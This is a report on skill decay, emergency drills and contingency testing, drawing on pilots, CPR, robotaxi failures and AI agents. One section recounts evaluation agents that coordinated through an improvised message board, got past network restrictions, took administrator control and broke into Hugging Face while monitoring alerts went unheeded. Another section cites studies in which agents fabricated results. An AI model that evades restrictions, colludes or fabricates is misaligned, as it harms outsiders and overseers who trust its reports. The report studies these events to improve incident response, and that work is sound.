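| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 | about 50% |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 84% |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 94% |
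| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 82% |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 74% |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 92% |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 85% |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 90% |

Arthur and colleagues give an effect size of −1.4 for performance after more than a year, which means that about 92% of newly trained people would outperform the average person retested. In the same passage, they misread this as the average participant performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound small.

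The losses in the table do not grow steadily, because each row combines different studies of different tasks. Half the measurements cover intervals of one to seven days, only three cover more than a year, and most come from laboratory experiments. The table is therefore good evidence that disuse can cause large losses, but a poor guide to how much a particular skill will fade after a given number of months.

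The loss also varied by type of task, averaging −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive ones, such as solving problems and making decisions. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task, so the gap may be smaller for staff who rehearse this way.

Earlier reviews had concluded that the most important influence on how well people retain a skill was how well they learned it in the first place, especially how long they kept practising after their first success, which is called overlearning. If someone needs ten attempts to complete a task without an error, five more attempts count as 50% overlearning. The 1998 analysis found only a weak effect of overlearning, but just 30 measurements included information about it, and the amounts of extra practice were similar.

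*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) updates this work with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, many of them covering longer intervals. It estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture. It covers only skills that involve physical movement. The older analysis found a difference between physical and cognitive tasks, so an engineer who has to diagnose a half-finished database move may forget faster.

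Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the same research, mentions a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. A certificate is weak evidence that someone still has a skill they have not used since earning it.

Tatel also warns that people relearn a skill while researchers are testing it. If a retention test allows several attempts, the later ones partly reflect practice gained during the test. A company that wants to know how its engineers would do in an emergency should therefore record their first attempt, before any coaching or warm-up.

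### Practice every month or once a year

The 2019 randomised trial *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* assigned people to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. In each session, they did two minutes of chest compressions with visual feedback and spoken coaching, and had up to three attempts to reach an "excellent" standard. That standard required at least 90% of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest rising fully each time.

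After a year, the researchers tested all the groups, 167 people in total.

| Practice interval | People who reached the standard at one year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly better than any of the longer intervals. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 40 people, so the differences among the three-, six- and twelve-month groups could easily be due to chance. The monthly group had both more sessions and more recent ones, and the trial cannot separate these effects. It measured compression quality on a manikin, not patient survival.

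ILCOR, an international body that reviews the evidence on resuscitation, included the trial in a review of 17 studies, 13 of them randomised, on spaced resuscitation training. The exact intervals may not apply to other skills, but an interval short enough for testing a machine can still be too long for keeping its operator in practice. Rehearsing the company's restore every three months was the easiest way to find a broken script, but an engineer who performs the restore only that often may be slow and make mistakes.

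### What automation does to practice

Before the company bought an agent, its engineers moved databases by hand and kept their skills through ordinary work. Now the agent makes all 200 moves a year, and the engineers take over only when it runs into a problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automatic system fails. Operators get the hardest cases after losing the routine work that kept them in practice. She argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

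Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation while a second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

The 16 pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows a pilot which control movements to make, turned off. When they flew an arrival with both off, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and missed seven of 48 speeds by more than 10 knots. These results did not differ significantly from those with the autopilot on. When they had to abandon a landing, however, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director on and two of 32 with it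 off.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight without the computer that normally navigates. None had recently practised the older method, which uses radio beacons. They could still tune the equipment, but seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a significant error.

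The researchers also created three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would have identified them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One altimeter gave false readings | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 strayed from the assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator gave false readings | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 strayed from the assigned heading |
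| Every airspeed display was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed the problem, but many did not deal with it in time. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Eight set off the warning at least four times.

Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because the pilots had not taken the same test before their years of automated flying. Diagnosing false airspeed readings may also be harder than holding a course. The more often pilots' minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that following the computer's work closely may help preserve the skill, although a correlation among 16 pilots cannot establish that.

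*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths. In examinations without the tool, doctors detected growths less often after its introduction than before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Doctors used to the tool might also have searched less carefully without it, although they still knew how. That would harm patients too, but would need a different remedy. A team could separate the explanations by asking the same doctors to examine the same recordings, without AI, before and after a period of using the tool.

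### How often to drill, and how much to reveal

A drill is a rehearsal in which people carry out an emergency procedure with real or simulated tools. A team that drills every year can still leave most of its members out of practice. Suppose 12 engineers take turns on call, and their company holds four drills a year for the one on duty. Each engineer averages one drill every three years. If the dates are random, an engineer has a 71% chance of missing all four drills in a given year.

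Short individual exercises can fill the gap. Once a month, each engineer could restore one small table from memory and compare the steps with the written procedure. At 15 minutes per exercise, this would take the 12 engineers a total of 36 hours a year. The full drills would still be needed to test how people work together and hand over tasks.

Drills also need some surprise. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In an experiment by Landman and colleagues (described in PsyPost, 2018), 20 airline pilots practised manoeuvres in a simulator of an unfamiliar aircraft. Those whose training had been less predictable later used throttle and airspeed more effectively in a surprise situation.

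The 747 experiment also suggests this, though its sample was small. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults. If every database drill begins with a corrupted copy, engineers may learn to start a restore without checking what is wrong. The next drill could begin with a slow server, for which a restore would be the wrong response.

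An announced drill can show whether people know the procedure, but not whether anyone would notice a page at 3 a.m. The company can announce both the date and the fault for the first drill, keep the fault secret in later ones, and eventually keep the date secret too. One person outside the drill should watch for real emergencies and have the authority to stop the drill.

### Using the real tools

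In the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, people lost far more skill when they were retested in different conditions from their training. The effect size was −2.07, compared with −0.94 in similar conditions, although only four measurements came from different conditions. Practising with the actual emergency login and console reduces the difference between training and real use, and can reveal that the login has expired.

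When Cloudflare's own security products locked staff out during its 2025 outages, only a few people could use the emergency routes around them, and those routes gave access to few tools. After adding backup routes, the company ran exercises for small teams, then held a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 participants. Cloudflare relies on automation to keep the routes working and on drills to keep its engineers able to use them under pressure.

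It also set up a communications team to work alongside the engineers during major incidents, and that team practised writing clear, regular updates for customers. Communication is easy to leave out of a technical drill, but an engineer who has to stop every few minutes to answer managers' questions will take longer to repair the fault.

The number of participants shows that Cloudflare made a serious effort, but the company did not report how many gained access, how long it took, what went wrong or when the next drill would be. If access skills fade as quickly as the accuracy of the physical skills in the 2025 meta-analysis, then by late October 2026 the participants will have lost about half of what they gained, unless they have practised again.

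### Measuring the drill and repairing what it finds

A drill needs a time limit for each step as well as a definition of success. Otherwise, a team can finish hours late and still record a pass. Here is an invented result for an unannounced drill in which the company's agent stops halfway through a database move:

| Step | Time limit after the page | Actual time | What went wrong | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
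| Engineer answers the page | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Nothing | None |
| Engineer opens the emergency console | 10 minutes | 31 minutes | Her access had expired | Renew access automatically and test every engineer's login each week |
| Engineer chooses to finish or undo the move | 20 minutes | 58 minutes | The procedure did not explain how to tell which server had the newer records | Add the check to the procedure and to the monthly exercise |
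| Both servers hold consistent data | 60 minutes | 93 minutes | Earlier delays | Repeat the drill within a month |

The engineer finished 33 minutes late. She lost 21 minutes to the expired login, which no training would have prevented. She then took 27 minutes to make the decision instead of the planned ten, partly because the instructions were incomplete. Once she had decided, she finished the work in 35 minutes, within the planned 40. The company should therefore fix the login and the instructions before judging her skill or whether she needs more training.

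Each repair needs an owner and a due date. A different engineer should then repeat the drill, since the first one now knows about the flaw.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity abilities. The incident shows how people at an AI developer responded to a series of unusual alerts. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on it with a detailed timeline.

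| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to agents in the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
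| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents' activity had made an internal software service unavailable | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and made repairs. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 |
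| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running |

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion began, the monitoring tool worked, and responders correctly identified which evaluation the activity came from and how the agents were communicating. They then misjudged whether the activity was serious enough to stop the run. Similarly, nearly all of the airline pilots noticed the faulty instruments, but many then failed to act correctly.

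The decision looks worse now than it could have at the time, because agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to probe computers and some suspicious activity was normal. OpenAI acknowledges "with the benefit of hindsight" that early signals could have triggered a faster response. It does not say how many similar alerts its staff had investigated and rightly dismissed, and without that number readers can't judge how well staff were making these decisions.

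Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion either. After the more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found, but staff had not yet recognised the wider pattern of agents working together to get around their restrictions. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes both the June alert and the observations in May as missed warnings.

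On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that had been receiving little traffic. A drill should end when someone has checked an independent list of what was running, because a drill that ends when somebody presses the stop button would not reveal this kind of omission.

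### The 30-minute rule

Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so an hour can pass between detection and the pause. The most severe alerts page someone day or night.

Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas on 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Responders can also end an experiment without first finding a senior manager. If the same limit had applied to the alert on 19 July, with an immediate page, the pause would have been due at 12:33 UTC, about two hours before agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to the company's timeline.

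The rule would help less if staff disagreed about what a false alarm is. The June alert was accurate because agents were misusing the network, but a responder could still have called it false by arguing that such behaviour was normal in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI therefore needs to define a false alarm as an alert whose reported activity did not happen or was explicitly permitted, and to have staff practise on borderline cases.

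Frequent false alarms can also teach people to dismiss alerts. If one severe alert in 200 is real, a responder who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5% of the time. A developer could measure how staff handle real alerts by planting two harmless but realistic incidents a month among the ordinary alerts. If responders paused the activity in all 24 cases in a year, the 95% upper bound on their rate of wrong dismissals would be about 12%, provided they could not tell the planted alerts from real ones.

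### What AI developers have disclosed about plans and drills

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The company says these incidents do not always fit the usual safety or security categories and may need specialists from several teams. The new procedure will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

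These additions address several of the weaknesses in the timeline. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations by type across the company, and a system to end them automatically if nobody answers the page. Its plan includes automated security tests and attacks by its own AI agents to check whether its controls work. The plan does not mention drills for the people who receive the alerts.

Less is public about how Anthropic's staff would respond. Axios reports that the company's automated monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. It also reports that Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether the monitoring detects sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. Such a test helps find weaknesses in the monitoring, but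 it does not show how an employee would respond to an ambiguous alert at night.

A developer could test this by replaying the evidence available to OpenAI's staff on 27 June, with names and details changed, to responders who do not know its source. It could then publish how many responders paused the run, how long they took and what the developer changed afterwards, without revealing how the agents carried out the attack.

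## Checking the fallback manoeuvres of driverless cars

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it has to reach a safe state on its own, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. A typical example is a car parked at the kerb with its hazard lights flashing. Engineers pre-approve the manoeuvres for reaching this state, so each one is a contingency branch. Software chooses among them, often in a fraction of a second, and it can choose well only if it has correctly identified what happened.

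The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE International defines levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably have a lower automation rating.

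Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, prepared several fallback manoeuvres. Cruise (2024) published an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent that lists the responses to malfunctions:

| Condition of the car | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
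| Degraded driving performance | Pull over and park |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering out of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

A separate system chose what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

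### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Koopman's timeline, drawn mainly from Exponent's review, gives times in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking now would have avoided contact |
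| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

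Exponent, quoted by The Autopian, explains that the collision system placed the pedestrian beside the car at the moment of impact, although she was in front of it. Koopman adds that the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

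Pulling over is a reasonable manoeuvre after a light side impact with another car, because it clears the lane for other traffic. The defect was in the trigger, which selected the manoeuvre when the car should have stayed still. Engineers could have tested the pull-over on hundreds of streets without finding this defect, because the car was able to pull over. They also had to test whether the software chose the right manoeuvre after different collisions.

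The wheel slip triggered another contingency branch, also through a wrong diagnosis. The software treated the slip as a malfunction, but the wheel was slipping because of the woman trapped under the car. The branch still reduced the harm, because without it the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Let q be the chance that someone is underneath the car, D the harm from pulling over in that case, and S the harm from staying in the lane when nobody is underneath. Pulling over has the lower expected harm only if qD < (1 − q)S, or q < S/(S + D). If D is 1,000 times S, q has to be below about 0.1%. An estimate that low is hard to justify just after the car has hit something and lost track of a pedestrian.

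Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed remote staff's approval before moving again. The car waited only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over when staff connected. Staff also had trouble passing on what they saw. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote operator saw the pull-over, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one person told investigators that staff abandoned it because it required too much manual work.

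### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 driving systems. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the recall report does not give the new rule for choosing between staying in place and pulling over. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the car would respond to a slightly different collision, or whether it might now stay on a tram track when it should move.

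The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, they had a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a collision, so doing so would have been weak evidence that the branch was safe. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one to support a claim that the rate was below one per 100 million miles.

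The same rate matters much more for a large fleet than for one car. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have such a collision once every three and a half months to three years.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

The Cruise collision would probably have caused less harm if the car had requested human guidance before moving. Waymo's robotaxis sometimes request such guidance, but in December 2025 they waited too long for a response.

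On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases, a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer before moving.

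Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. This count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as those at dark signals. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars. It also reports that someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times.

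According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it, although Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first few hours. Later, another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the count too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

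The hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

### Why a branch can work for one car and fail for a fleet

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, so any example that needs this ratio has to use invented numbers.

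Suppose 40 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 80 requests a minute. During a power cut, each car drives for five minutes on average before it needs confirmation. The table leaves out random bunching of requests.

| Cars in the area | Requests answered per minute | Average time stopped | Cars stopped at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 18 | 30 seconds | 9 |
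| 400 | 73 | 30 seconds | 36 |
| 800 | 80 | 5 minutes | 400 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 15 minutes | 1,200 |

The assistants reach their limit at 440 cars. Beyond that, they can keep only 400 moving, so each additional car adds one to the number standing still. A test with one car, or even 100, would show that the branch works well.

Real streets can be worse than this example because stopped cars block others. Smith noticed some of Waymo's robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car may then request help too, much as retries add to the load on an overloaded cloud service. Smith also points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help.

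Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. The checks became a problem as the fleet grew. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. In the example, if each car requested confirmation every 20 minutes instead of every five, only about 20 of the 800 would be standing still at any moment.

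This change also removes some human checks. Waymo's records could show how much protection is lost. If remote staff almost always confirmed that a car could proceed, the checks added little, but if staff often told it to wait, removing checks could lead to more collisions. The blackout marking is a new trigger, and someone has to test what happens when it comes late or covers the wrong streets.

### New rules and another traffic jam in 2026

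California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area off limits. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, Transport Topics reports in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

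An order to leave an area is another contingency path that many cars have to run at once. A company could send the order within two minutes while its cars remained stuck behind one another. A useful drill would therefore measure both when the company sent the order and when the last car left.

Three days after the provisions took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor described cars stopped in traffic lanes and shuttle buses trapped behind them. Crowds and heavy traffic caused the problem this time, so a fix for dark traffic lights would have done little to help. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches.

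The mayor wants companies to prove they can handle such events before deploying their cars. In February, SFMTA had asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and exercises to test them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for regulation of remote assistance. Her proposal and SFMTA's would cover the number of people available to help, which tests of a single car leave out.

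### Simulations and closed tracks

In scenario simulation, engineers run the driving software on a virtual street and vary details such as a pedestrian's position or another car's speed. After the October collision, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to see whether the problem could recur.

The simulation has to include the sensors' blind spots. If it gives the software the pedestrian's true position, the software will never misclassify a frontal impact as a side impact, and the simulation will not reveal the defect.

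On a closed track, engineers can place a soft dummy low in front of a car and check what the sensors detect and whether the car stays still after the impact. This tests the trigger and the manoeuvre together on real hardware. But each run takes time and may damage the car, so engineers can test only a few of the possible positions and speeds.

Neither method tests a shared queue unless engineers add one. For the power cut, a company could simulate the whole fleet and send the resulting requests to its remote staff at a realistic rate. It could then measure how long cars wait and how many streets they block.

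### Making rare events frequent

Even a fast simulator wastes most of its runs if rare events happen in it only as often as in real traffic. Suppose a company wants to know how often its car will pull over with someone underneath. In its traffic model, a person ends up under the car in one in 1,000 collisions, and the software then wrongly pulls over 20% of the time. The failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 per collision. In 10,000 simulated collisions, the company can expect only two failures and has a 14% chance of seeing none.

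Importance sampling makes the rare event frequent and then corrects the result. The company puts a person under the car in half the runs. It gives each run a weight, which is the real probability of that kind of collision divided by its probability in the simulation:

- With a person underneath: 0.001/0.5 = 0.002
- With nobody underneath: 0.999/0.5 = 1.998

About 5,000 of the 10,000 runs now include a person, and about 1,000 of those fail. To estimate the failure rate, the company adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs: 1,000 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0002. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

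This precision depends on the model of the rare event. The table shows how three mistakes would affect the result.

| Mistake | Estimated failure rate | True failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People end up under the car in five of 1,000 collisions, not one | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| The simulated sensors are too good, so the software fails in 2% of these cases instead of 20% | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Half of all failures involve a person thrown by another car, which the simulator never produces | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

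More runs would reduce the random error but leave these biases unchanged. The last mistake is easy to make because engineers have to imagine a scenario before they can include it. Koopman says that Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian in an incident like the one in October.

The company should also be careful about the collisions it considers harmless. Each run of such a collision has a weight of 1.998, so a single failure among them would add 0.0002 to the estimate and double it. Even if none of the 5,000 runs fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.0006 for their contribution, which is three times the estimate.

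A fleet simulator also has to model events that affect many cars at once. If it gives each of 800 cars an independent 1% chance of meeting a dark traffic light in a given minute, about eight cars will meet one, and it will almost never produce a minute in which hundreds do. To reproduce the December jam, it has to simulate the power cut as a single event that affects every car in the area.

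## Testing how AI agents recover from failures

An AI agent has to choose among its contingency branches, as the Cruise robotaxi did when it wrongly pulled over instead of staying still. The agent's recovery can fail in three ways. It can fail to detect the problem, for example by accepting an incomplete copy of a database as finished. It can detect the problem but choose the wrong branch, such as retrying a request that the server will always refuse. Or it can choose the right branch but carry it out badly, for example by restoring the wrong snapshot.

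Researchers study these failures by injecting faults into the agent's tools, much as engineers do with ordinary software. A test that records only whether the agent finished its task cannot show where the recovery went wrong.

### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Experts make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few of the situations that follow a mistake. When the policy makes a mistake, it may reach a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. The policy's own errors thus cause distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use.

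*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a limit on the resulting cost that Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell had proved earlier. If the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, then the policy's expected total cost is at most εT² higher than the expert's. For some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

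The table shows what this means for ε = 0.01 and T = 100.

| After a mistake, the policy | Expected number of wrong steps |
| --- | --- |
| Is back on course at the next step | εT = 1 |
| Needs five steps to get back on course | About 5 |
| Never gets back on course | About 37 |
| Upper bound for any task | εT² = 100 |

The figure of 37 is the sum, over all 100 steps, of the probability that the first mistake has happened by step t, which is 1 − 0.99^t. The upper bound equals the total number of steps, so it rules out nothing in this example.

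Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects corrections in the states the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to the second step.

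At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. For the database move, an engineer could run the agent on a test database and notice that it is about to repeat a write the server has already stored. She would record "check whether the record exists" as the right action, and the next version would train on that example.

After enough rounds, the guaranteed limit on the extra cost is about uεT plus a constant. The error rate ε is measured on the states collected during training, and may be higher than the 1% measured on the expert's states. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows roughly in proportion to T. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and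 the guarantee is no better than before. Such actions need to be prevented, for example by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

The εT² bound is a worst case for a policy that only imitates an expert, so it does not imply that a modern agent with a 1% error rate per step will fail most 100-step tasks. Developers also train language models in ways other than imitation, and an agent can often read an error message and correct itself. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much one mistake harms the rest of a task.

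Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request. The agent could notice the mistake only from the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The seven models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) are old, and the high error rate without the change is partly due to a harness that did not tell them the tools' parameter names. The comparison still shows that a single early mistake often went uncorrected.

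### Missing the trigger

An agent's tool can fail with an error message, or it can return wrong data that looks normal. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared both kinds of fault. Its software records a run with working tools, then replays it with one tool response changed, so any difference in the agent's behaviour comes from the fault. The tests covered 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios each. An agent passed if it reported or avoided the problem instead of inventing an answer or following a planted instruction.

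| Model | Visible errors (of 40) | Defective data (of 40) | Security attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in each of two harnesses | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

All five agents did worst on defective data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year attached. Llama and both Gemini agents presented it as current. The other two gave a newer figure.

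Mazumder and Lia wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Ten scenarios per fault is also a small sample. Even if all ten pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, also found this weakness, using different faults. They gave agents 30 tasks on a real file system with working databases. Each task had an alternative route around the fault. They injected faults into 2,100 runs and graded the runs against known answers.

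| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. For example, one agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. An honest report of failure, such as "the data is unavailable", is much less dangerous because someone can act on it.

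Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that a success rate alone would have hidden. Fabrication also varied with the type of fault, occurring in 38.3% of runs with truncated results and 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission. In a further test that changed only the content of the faulty response, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

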